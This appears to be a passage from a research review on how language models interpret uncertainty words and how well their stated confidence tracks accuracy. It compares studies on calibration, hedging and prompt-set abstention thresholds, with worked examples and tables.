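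If told that Maria thinks it likely that the capital of Peru is Lima, a reader who knows that it is may report their own certainty instead of hers. The baseline therefore uses 60 statements that no reader could check, such as that Maria's boss has two pets, so that readers can judge only by the uncertainty word. Belem and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 60 statements that readers could check, half true and half false, which they wrote from easy trivia questions. Any difference between the answers for true and false statements shows how much readers' own knowledge affects them.

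On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person. Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of human answers that matched it exactly. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Google's Gemini 25.4%. Always giving the most popular human answer would score 27.6%.

That doesn't mean the models understand the words better than people do. People disagree with one another, which lowers their average score, and a model that stays near the middle of the human range will match more of them. GPT-4's answers also varied far less than people's. For a typical expression, the middle half of the human answers covered 15 points, while the middle half of GPT-4's covered about one. The two weakest models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, missed the human averages by about 20 points, which is not much better than answering at random.

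### What the model believes

The models read uncertainty words less like people when they had information about whether the statement was true. The six models that had agreed best with people gave the same word a number that was, on average, 7 points higher in a true statement than in a false one. For example, if Maria and Gary each call a different statement "likely" and only Maria's is true, the models tend to rate her as more confident than him. People showed a much smaller gap.

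The gap varied widely between words. It was 49.5 points for "possible" and, in most models, about 6 for "uncertain". It also tended to be larger for positive words such as "likely" than for negative ones such as "unlikely". Belem and colleagues don't explain why the gap is so much larger for "possible" than for the other words. One guess is that "possible" can mean either "not ruled out" or "low odds", which makes it easier for a model to interpret the word in line with its own beliefs.

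Belem and colleagues checked that truth was a fair stand-in for what the models believed, by asking four of them outright whether each statement was true, false or unknown. GPT-4 called every true statement true, 93% of the false ones false and all of the uncheckable ones unknown. The gap also appeared in nine of the ten models when they tried 400 more statements from school science questions, where it ranged from about 6 points to 17. It persisted when they let three OpenAI models answer with some randomness instead of always giving their most probable answer. (The exact size is harder to pin down. Belem and colleagues describe the gaps on the science statements as smaller than the original ones, which doesn't fit with an original average of only 7 points.)

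The bias can also appear in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines about two invented studies. When scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. When they thought it "probable" that early vaccination raised the chances of autism, it wrote that the study suggested a "possible link". The second headline doesn't report how confident the scientists were, though most readers will welcome its caution.

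Belem and colleagues ran these experiments between April and June 2024. The largest newer study leaves out the speaker and the statement, so it can't show whether the bias has shrunk since then.

### Other people, other prompts

Another comparison, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found less agreement between models and people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely", but the medians were the same for "almost certain" and "about even". In an article for general readers, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader takes it to mean about 65%.

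The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Tang and colleagues tested whether a model's answers have the same distribution as people's. A model that puts "likely" at 80% nearly every time will fail that test if people's answers range widely around 65%. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model agrees with the crowd better than one person does, and the same model could pass that test. The studies also took their human answers from different surveys. For someone writing an instruction, the results suggest that a model's reading of "likely" may be 15 points from the typical reader's, but that a colleague's may be just as far off.

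Rewording the prompt can also change a model's estimates. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, the median estimate for "highly likely" changed by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", it changed by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Translation may account for some of the change for "we doubt", since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". Changing the subject of the sentence from "he" to "she" made no significant difference to either model's estimates.

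*Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game*, a 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with people, found two phrases that GPT-4 interpreted differently in a financial and a medical setting. In the published version, GPT-4 gave "low risk" a probability of 85% when it described investments going up and 10% when it described a headache as a side effect. This difference makes some sense, because a low-risk investment will probably do well, while a low risk of headache means there probably won't be one. The other phrase, "not certain", is closer in meaning to "unsure". If GPT-4's interpretation of it depends on the topic, the instruction "abstain if you are not certain" could also be interpreted differently in a financial assistant and a medical one, although GPT-4 wasn't judging its own answers in this study.

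### Eleven words without a sentence

Unlike Belem and colleagues, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested uncertainty words without any context in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked how probable an event described by each one is. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and each answered ten times per expression. Petridis and colleagues compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected from 20 studies of people.

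On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do, but they placed most of the other words somewhat higher. The largest difference was again for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed most on this word. The upward shift looked slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was about 2 points, and Petridis and colleagues consider it only suggestive.

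Models also come closer than people to treating "unlikely" as the exact reverse of "likely", which would make the percentages for the two words add up to 100. The models' percentages add up to about 96, and people's to 85. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals are 91 for models and 84 for people.

Petridis and colleagues then repeated the test but asked each model to explain its number in a few sentences. For most words, this made a model's ten answers more alike, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it made the models differ more from one another. Some explanations show what went wrong. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes gave "impossible" 50% because it had no further context, and at least once gave it 90%. The open model gpt-oss-20b answered 1% for "almost certain" because it estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt instead of interpreting the phrase.

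Several larger models had answered consistently on "possible" without an explanation but became less consistent when they had to give one. Petridis and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation brought out the word's competing meanings, so a model settled on different meanings in different attempts. They had too few answers per model to test this. They also used only one wording for each prompt, which may account for some of the upward shift.

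### From a number to a word and back

A model that gives sensible numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" could still choose odd words when it starts from a number. Reagan and colleagues had tested people both from words to numbers and from numbers to words, and found the results highly consistent. Petridis and colleagues tested models by giving each one a number from 0 to 100 and asking for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model turned 80 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 88, the error was 8. They ran this test 150 times per model.

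Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few different numbers has to round. Suppose it has k of them, spaced evenly, so that each covers a stretch 100/k wide. A number picked at random from such a stretch is on average a quarter of its width from the middle, which gives a smallest possible error of

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}.$$

The average error is 6.25 points with four values and 25 with one. A model that always answered 50, regardless of the question, would therefore have an average error of 25, so a model's error must be below 25 before its answers show any useful link between words and numbers.

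| Model | Average round-trip error | Smallest error possible with the numbers it used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

The larger models are consistent with themselves to within a few points. Four small models did worse than always answering 50 would have. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's starting and final numbers thousands of times to test whether the real pairing was better than a random one. It wasn't for Mistral 7B, and the result for Llama 3 8B was borderline. Gemma 4 8B produced about three different phrases when it was given the same number five times.

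Choosing an uncertainty phrase is harder for language models when they start from data than when they start from a stated number. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty measurements, such as people's test scores, and asked which phrase best described the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency but fell well short of perfect on most. It scored high on one measure by repeatedly picking the same phrase as the probability rose, which avoids putting phrases in the wrong order but doesn't distinguish the cases. Asking it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one measure.

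### How "likely" came to mean zero

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares human values for uncertainty phrases with GPT-4o's. In its main table, GPT-4o's value for "likely" is 0.000, which is surprising given the results above.

Duan and colleagues combined several studies of how people interpret uncertainty phrases into a list of 115 phrases, each with an average value between 0 and 1. The list includes some of the "sure" family, which most research leaves out. "Sure" is at 0.83, "fairly confident" at 0.76, "not sure" at 0.42, "not certain" at 0.40 and "uncertain" at 0.356. The values for "sure" and "not sure" each rest on 96 ratings and apparently come from a single study, which used a scale from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues rescaled those ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.42 means that people rated "not sure" a little below the middle of the scale on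 average, not that they gave it a probability of 42%.

They got the models' values in a completely different way. They never asked a model what "likely" means. They gave it exam and trivia questions, told it to work uncertainty phrases into its answers, and marked the answers right or wrong. An algorithm then looked for the set of values that best predicted which answers were right. In the simplest case, where a phrase appears alone in each answer, the algorithm chooses the phrase's value c to minimize the average of

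$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c),$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share a of those answers is right, the average is lowest when c = a. The phrase's value is then just the share of answers containing it that were right. (The full method averages the values when an answer contains several phrases, and pulls phrases with similar spelling toward each other.)

So 0.000 for "likely" means roughly that the answers in which GPT-4o used the word were wrong, not that GPT-4o takes it to mean "impossible". The values for other models and questions show how far the accuracy of answers containing a word can be from what the word means.

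| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, science questions | GPT-3.5, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.880 | not listed |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 | not listed | not listed |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 | not listed | 0.997 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.908 |
| Not certain | 0.400 | not listed | 0.960 | not listed |

On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 also has a value of 0.008 for "highly likely", far below its value for "likely". On the science questions, GPT-4o has the same value, 0.355, for "very likely", "because", "can" and five other phrases. These values probably reflect a shortage of examples rather than what the phrases mean. The algorithm learned from 300 questions per dataset, so it probably saw each phrase only a few times, and a phrase that appeared in a couple of wrong answers would get a value near zero.

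Petridis and colleagues asked what an uncertainty word means, whereas Duan and colleagues calculated how often a model is right when it uses the word. Duan and colleagues' conclusion that models and people attach very different numbers to these words therefore need not contradict Petridis and colleagues' findings. A weather forecaster can know that "likely" means about 70% and still say rain is likely before many dry days. GPT-4o was in both studies, and its round-trip error of 7 points in Petridis and colleagues' study would be hard to explain if it read "likely" as 0%.

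The values that Duan and colleagues found still give reason not to use human averages to interpret a model's hedges. Two studies of models' own hedges, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), also found that the confidence a given phrase reflects changes from one set of questions to the next.

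### From reading a word to obeying it

The experiments with speakers and isolated words test only how a model interprets words such as "likely". When a sentence says that Maria thinks something is likely, it supplies her confidence, and the model only has to translate that into a number. To follow an instruction such as "answer only if your answer is likely to be correct", the model must also estimate its own chance of being right and abstain when that chance is too low. The experiments required neither, so a model could put Maria's confidence at 70% every time and still answer every question.

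The belief bias may also make the threshold in an instruction change from one question to the next. The statement being judged is now the model's own answer, and a model with this bias reads "likely" as a higher number when it believes the statement. Suppose it reads "likely" as 75% for answers on familiar topics and 65% for answers on obscure ones. It would then withhold a familiar answer with a 70% chance of being right but give an obscure answer with the same chance.

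Whether this happens depends on what causes the bias. Suppose the number r that a model reads into a word is a blend of the word's ordinary meaning m and the model's own confidence p in the answer, with a weight w below 1 on its confidence:

$$r=(1-w)\,m+w\,p.$$

The model answers when its confidence p exceeds the threshold r, which equals wp + (1−w)m. This simplifies to p > m, so the blend doesn't change any decision. For example, if m is 0.7 and w is 0.2, the threshold is 74% for an answer held with 90% confidence and 66% for one held with 50% confidence. The model gives the first answer and withholds the second, as it would with a fixed threshold of 70%. The bias would matter only if it depended on something other than the confidence that the model compares with the threshold, such as how familiar the topic is. Researchers could test this by keeping the instruction fixed and checking whether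 models start to abstain at the same level of confidence on familiar and obscure topics. None of the studies here did so.

None of them appears to have asked a model how it interprets "unsure" or "slightly unsure" either. The nearest words they tried on models are "uncertain", which Belem and colleagues included, and "not certain", which GPT-4 interpreted differently in different settings. Eight of the ten models in Belem and colleagues' study gave higher numbers to stronger phrases, on a list that included "somewhat likely", "likely" and "very likely", which gives some reason to expect models to handle degrees of doubt. But those phrases describe how probable an event is, not how sure someone is of an answer, so a model that handles "somewhat likely" well could still misread "slightly unsure".

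## When a model says it is sure or unsure, how often is it right?

A model that interprets "slightly unsure" exactly as the developer meant it can still abstain on the wrong questions, because it also needs a confidence estimate that tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The most widely tested estimate is verbalized confidence, which is how confident the model says it is.

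### Right order, wrong numbers

Suppose a model answers six questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | 99% | 97% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The model is right half the time, but its average confidence is about 95%, so it is very poorly calibrated. If it followed an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident, it would answer all six questions and get three wrong. However, its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A developer who knew this and set the threshold at 96.5% would get two answers, both right.

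Discrimination is the ability of a confidence estimate to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the table, the right answer has higher confidence in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance level is 0.5. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bands of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. All six answers here have confidence between 90% and 100%, but only half are right, so the calibration error is about 45 percentage points.

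ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was similarly overconfident in research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked it to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its stated chances still helped to distinguish the conjectures it settled from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

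That AUROC is a rough estimate because it rests on nine successes. The selection probably also made the overconfidence look worse, since a list of the problems that seem most solvable will include many whose difficulty the model underestimated. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, and they may behave differently from confidence in an answer it has already given.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC. In the experiments with the ten-phrase scale, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports calibration errors of 16 to 27 points for the models' stated confidence. Adjusting the numbers to match accuracy on a separate set of questions reduced the errors to about 3 points or less. The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60 before the adjustment, and this kind of adjustment can't raise it because it doesn't reorder the answers. The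 adjustment also doesn't help a model decide for itself whether it is "unsure" unless someone gives it the adjusted numbers.

### Asking for a percentage

Early results were fairly hopeful. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state better calibrated confidence, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models contain real information about which questions they can answer correctly. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that models were often overconfident when asked how sure they were, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

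Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked for an answer and a probability. Some questions were close to unanswerable, such as one about the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was recent at the time, at 0.367.

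A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the score also rewards accuracy, and the volunteer was less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. The volunteer's actual confidence ratings therefore improved the score by about 0.10, while Gemini's improved it by only 0.04, possibly because the volunteer knew which answers they had managed to look up.

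Calibration depends as much on the kind of question as on the model. In *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), large models have almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without options, all 12 models have errors of 49 to 84 points. This is a problem for developers who rely on the instruction "say you don't know if you are unsure", because they would especially want it to work on short factual questions.

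Wu and colleagues also devised a score for confidence that someone will use to decide whether to show an answer. Take a user who shows an answer only if its stated confidence s is at least t, and who loses t/(1−t) points if it is wrong, the penalty that makes t the break-even point. Averaged over every threshold t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns s points and a wrong one earns

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s).$$

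A wrong answer therefore loses 1.4 points at 90% confidence and 3.6 at 99%. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and averaged −5.06 points, roughly what it would have scored by claiming 99.9% confidence in every answer. Two models with the same calibration error can score very differently here if one is nearly certain of a few wrong answers.

Discrimination is modest even in strong models. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, had 20 models say whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. The AUROC was 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.65 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the few it withdrew. (Two yes-or-no choices allow only four levels of confidence, which produces many ties and pulls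 the AUROC toward 0.5.)

DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.03. Only 25% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 99% of those it withdrew. Cacioli counts this as a failure of its confidence, and a developer who showed only the answers it kept would show mostly errors. But a model with no information about its errors would score near 0.5, and reversing R1's choices would give an AUROC of 0.97, the best in the study. It therefore seems more likely that R1 misread the question as its opposite, or that its replies were recorded incorrectly.

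The way researchers ask can also change the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.58 in Cacioli's test, but *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports 0.81 for the model's stated confidence on questions about tables.

 On those questions its P(True) did no better than chance, at 0.51.

Small open models may barely vary their confidence ratings. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87% to 97% of the ratings are at the top of the scale, so a threshold can catch only the few answers rated lower. Asking a small model how sure it is can evidently also make its answers less accurate. With a second prompt, which offered ten categories of confidence, accuracy fell below 5% for most of the models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

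### Asking for words

Hedging words may carry more information than percentages. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on hard multiple-choice questions. They collected a numeric confidence rating from each response and had another model judge how uncertain the wording sounded. The judged wording was better calibrated than the numeric ratings or the token probabilities, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For small models, part of this success is an artifact. These models often ignored the instructions and gave muddled responses, which the judge scored as uncertain and which were often wrong.

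A word is useful to a developer only if answers containing it are about equally accurate from one task to the next. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* tests this with seven models and seven datasets. It assigns a phrase such as "fairly certain" the accuracy of the answers containing it, much as Duan and colleagues did, and uses that value to predict accuracy on new questions. The average error is 8 points on new questions from the same dataset and 18 on questions from a different one. Numeric confidence has an error of 17 points, but the comparison favors the words because their values come from measured accuracy, while the models' percentages were not corrected.

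The order of a model's phrases by accuracy also changes from one dataset to another. The average rank correlation between datasets is only 0.21, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same. A phrase's accuracy mostly rises and falls with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, so "fairly certain" is a better indication of how hard the questions are than of whether a particular answer is right. The paper also criticizes the models for hardly ever using a phrase whose answers are right less than 10% of the time. That seems unfair, because all the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, where blind guessing is right 20% to 50% of the time.

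Hedging also depends on who the model is told it is talking to. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked commercial models such as GPT-4o mini the same 250 trivia questions while having them play an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models almost always expressed uncertainty when addressing a monarch. Across these settings, the link between wording and accuracy ranged from perfect to reversed, with confident phrases attached to wrong answers. People hedge out of politeness, and models may have learned to do the same from human writing.

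### Hedges and internal confidence

Researchers can also compare a model's hedging with its internal confidence instead of with the facts. They call a good match faithful calibration. A model that has 95% internal confidence in a false answer and states it without hedging is faithful, but the reader still gets a wrong answer.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* estimates a model's internal confidence in a statement by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many don't contradict it. It then averages this figure over all the sentences where the model uses a given phrase. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differs from the internal confidence of new sentences containing that phrase by 11 points on the same task and 26 points on a different one.

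The order of the phrases looks much steadier in this study than in the earlier one, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most of the 13 models. But the ranking counts sentences without any hedge as another phrase, and leaving them out changes the results for most of the models in this table.

| Model | Rank correlation between tasks, with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
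| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

These models are fairly reliable about whether to hedge, but much less consistent about which hedge they use for a given level of confidence. If they interpret instructions the way they write, they might respond to "unsure" but treat "slightly unsure" as the same thing. Interpreting a word is a different task from choosing one, though, and nobody has shown that these models do both the same way.

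Reasoning models write far more hedges, because they often question their own steps. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether those hedges match internal confidence. For each step, a judge model scores how decisive the wording sounds, D, and the researchers estimate internal confidence, C. Both run from 0 to 1, and faithfulness is

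$$F = 1-|D-C|.$$

They estimated C in three ways: from token probabilities, from the model's internal activity, and from how often resampled steps agreed with the original.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning examples made its wording less faithful to its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from internal activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The overall faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

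Gani and colleagues also tried prompts that had helped ordinary models match their wording to their confidence, including one that tells the model it has good access to its own confidence. These prompts had almost no effect on average faithfulness in reasoning models. The three estimates of internal confidence also differed. Across whole responses, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from resampling, so how faithful a model appears depends heavily on which estimate is used.

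Wording that matches a model's internal confidence more closely wouldn't always help the reader. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. Its wording had a decisiveness of 0.55, and its internal confidence was 0.82 by one estimate. Matching the wording to that confidence would have made it even more overconfident.

An earlier paper, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), finds that reasoning models state better calibrated confidence, and that ordinary models improve when examples prompt them to think slowly. This does not necessarily contradict Gani and colleagues, because the earlier paper compares stated confidence with accuracy, while they compare the wording of intermediate steps with internal confidence. A model can express doubt throughout its reasoning and still finish with a sensible percentage.

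### A shared basis for "might" and "I don't know"

If hedging and abstaining have a common cause inside a model, a change that makes it hedge should also make it abstain. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 450 short logic stories. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. If the story rules out white and black, the stamp must be in the yellow case. If it rules out only black, the stamp might be in the yellow case.

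The model responded to the stories in three formats: completing a sentence about the stamp, answering with the option of "I don't know", or rating its confidence from 1 to 5. Only a rating of 5 counted as certain. When the story settled the matter, the model was almost always correctly certain. When the story left it open, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time in the sentence format, 27% with the option to abstain and 80% with the rating. The 14% excludes replies that only listed the possible cases or repeated the story. The 80% may be inflated because the prompt asks how confident the model is "about the answer to the yes/no question", and a model could give a 5 because it is certain that the story leaves the question open.

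Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for the internal source of words like "might". They used transcoders, which are separately trained components that break a model's activity into many features, each active for a fairly specific pattern in the text. They picked the 20 features that ranked highest on a combination of how much more active they were in the uncertain stories and how strongly they pushed the next word toward "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". Switching these features off in stories where the model had correctly hedged made it reply with certainty every time. Switching off the 20 equivalent features for certainty had no effect. Certainty therefore seems to be the model's default, which a small group of features has to override for the model to hedge.

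Boosting the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the sentence format. The researchers then applied a threefold boost to the errors in the other formats. In the format with an option to abstain, 30 of 82 wrong answers became "I don't know". In the rating format, only 1 of 241 ratings of 5 fell.

The abstention result is good evidence that hedging and abstaining depend on some of the same features in this model, since the researchers chose the features for their effect on "might" and "could", and "I don't know" contains neither word. The overlap is only partial, because 52 of the 82 errors remained. The failure with ratings is harder to interpret. The model already gave "5" an average probability of 95% in those cases, so the boost may have had the right effect but been too weak to change the rating. Numeric confidence may also depend on other features. *Distilling Self-Consistency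 into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar that suggests this. They found that a model's internal signal for whether it is right and its signal for the confidence it will state lie in perpendicular directions, so one can change without the other.

The boost also doesn't show that the features improve selectivity. The researchers applied it only to errors, so we don't know how many right answers it would also have turned into "I don't know". They tested one small model with its reasoning mode off, on stories where all the relevant evidence is in the prompt. Other features may be involved when a model can't recall a fact, such as a date. The abstention prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the answer "cannot be determined". It didn't contain an uncertainty word, so the experiment doesn't show whether "unsure" or "slightly unsure" would activate the same features,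 or how strongly.

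## How can one measure the threshold that a phrase sets?

Suppose a developer changes "unsure" to "slightly unsure" in a prompt, and abstention rises from 20% to 35%. The new phrase did something, but the rise doesn't reveal the confidence level at which the model now stops answering, or whether the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers or right ones. A phrase that sets a reliable threshold should pass four tests:

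- Direction: a stricter phrase never lowers abstention, and the model never answers a question under the stricter phrase that it declined under the looser one.
- Size: the effective threshold is close to the one the writer intended.
- Stability: the threshold stays about the same across models, tasks and paraphrases of the instruction.
- Selectivity: the abstentions fall mostly on questions the model would have answered wrongly.

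The direction test compares decisions question by question because totals can hide reversals. A model might decline 30 of 100 questions under "unsure" and 40 under the stricter "slightly unsure", but answer 10 of the original 30 under the stricter phrase. Total abstention rises as it should, but a model that kept its confidence estimates fixed and only raised its threshold would have declined all 30 again. A model that ignores the phrase entirely also passes the test. Moon applies both parts of the test to numeric thresholds and calls them necessary but not sufficient.

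For the size test, the developer has to either decide beforehand that "slightly unsure" should mean a threshold of, say, 0.9, or just check whether two phrases set thresholds far enough apart to be useful.

A prompt that works on one model may not work on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a prompt with a numeric threshold worked on GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention with the threshold at 100%. At that threshold, 13 of the paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention. The Gemma results therefore show how the model behaves with favorable wording, and a developer who writes a single prompt might get one like the seven that produced 80% abstention or less.

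### From replies to a curve

That study also has a good method for estimating an effective threshold. Adapted to uncertainty words, it goes like this:

1. Ask every question without allowing the model to abstain. Record each answer, whether it is right, and the model's confidence in it.
2. Use a separate set of questions to adjust the confidence figures until they match accuracy.
3. Ask the same questions again in new conversations, once with each phrase, and change nothing else in the prompt.
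4. Mark each reply as an answer or an abstention.
5. For each phrase, fit a curve that relates the probability of abstaining to the confidence from step 1.

The usual curve is the logistic one,

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(b-kc),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where c is the confidence, b is the model's general inclination to abstain and k is the steepness. The model is as likely to abstain as to answer when b − kc = 0, so the effective threshold is b/k.

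In an invented example, k is 5 for both phrases, and b is 3 for "unsure" and 4.5 for "slightly unsure". The thresholds are then 3/5 = 0.6 and 4.5/5 = 0.9.

| Confidence | Abstention under "unsure" | Abstention under "slightly unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 73% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 38% |

The stricter phrase raises the abstention rate by 35 percentage points at a confidence of 0.8 but by only 19 at 0.4, so the change in the overall rate depends on the mix of questions. Thresholds are easier to compare across tests because they don't depend on that mix, as long as the curve fits.

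The steepness matters as much as the threshold. When the prompt contains "slightly unsure", a model with these curves withholds 38% of the answers it is completely confident in. If k were 50 and b were 30 for "unsure" and 45 for "slightly unsure", the thresholds would still be 0.6 and 0.9, but at a confidence of 0.8 the model would almost always answer under "unsure" and abstain 99% of the time under "slightly unsure". The first model is more realistic, since GPT-4o's fitted steepness in *Causal Evidence* was 4.9 when it could abstain but had no stated threshold. Most people who write such instructions probably imagine something like the second.

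Thresholds can also mislead when the curves differ in steepness. Suppose another phrase has b = 1.4 and k = 2. Its threshold is 0.7, which is stricter than the 0.6 for "unsure". But at a confidence of 0.2, the model abstains 73% of the time under this phrase and 88% under "unsure", so under the stricter phrase it gives more of the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Researchers should report the steepness along with the threshold, or better, the whole curve.

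Publishing the coefficients also lets readers check the threshold. *Causal Evidence* reports a threshold of about 77% for GPT-4o in its text, but the supplement's fit with confidence alone (b = 2.746, k = 4.871) gives 56%. The 77% comes from a fit that also includes question difficulty, but the researchers found that difficulty contributed only marginally, so it is hard to see how it could account for the 21-percentage-point difference.

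### When the curve gives no usable threshold

With a curve this gradual, some reversals are expected even if the phrases work. In the invented example, if chance affects each decision separately, the model will decline under "unsure" and then answer under "slightly unsure" on 0.27 × 0.38, or about 10%, of the questions with a confidence of 0.8. If the developer ran "unsure" twice, the model would decline the first time and answer the second on 0.27 × 0.73, or about 20%, of the same questions. A fair direction test therefore compares reversals between phrases with reversals between identical prompts.

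This randomness can be large. Moon gave OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, 100 questions five times each with a threshold of 75% in the prompt. When the model chose its words with some randomness, it made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions. Always picking the most probable next token removes this source of reversals.

A gradual curve can also come from a poor measure of confidence. *Causal Evidence* found that token-probability confidence and verbalized confidence each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, and that the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. If a model's decisions depend on both, a curve based on only one will look flatter than the real decision rule. If nearly all the stated confidences are above 0.9, as they were for most of Moon's models, there are too few low values to locate a threshold of 0.6.

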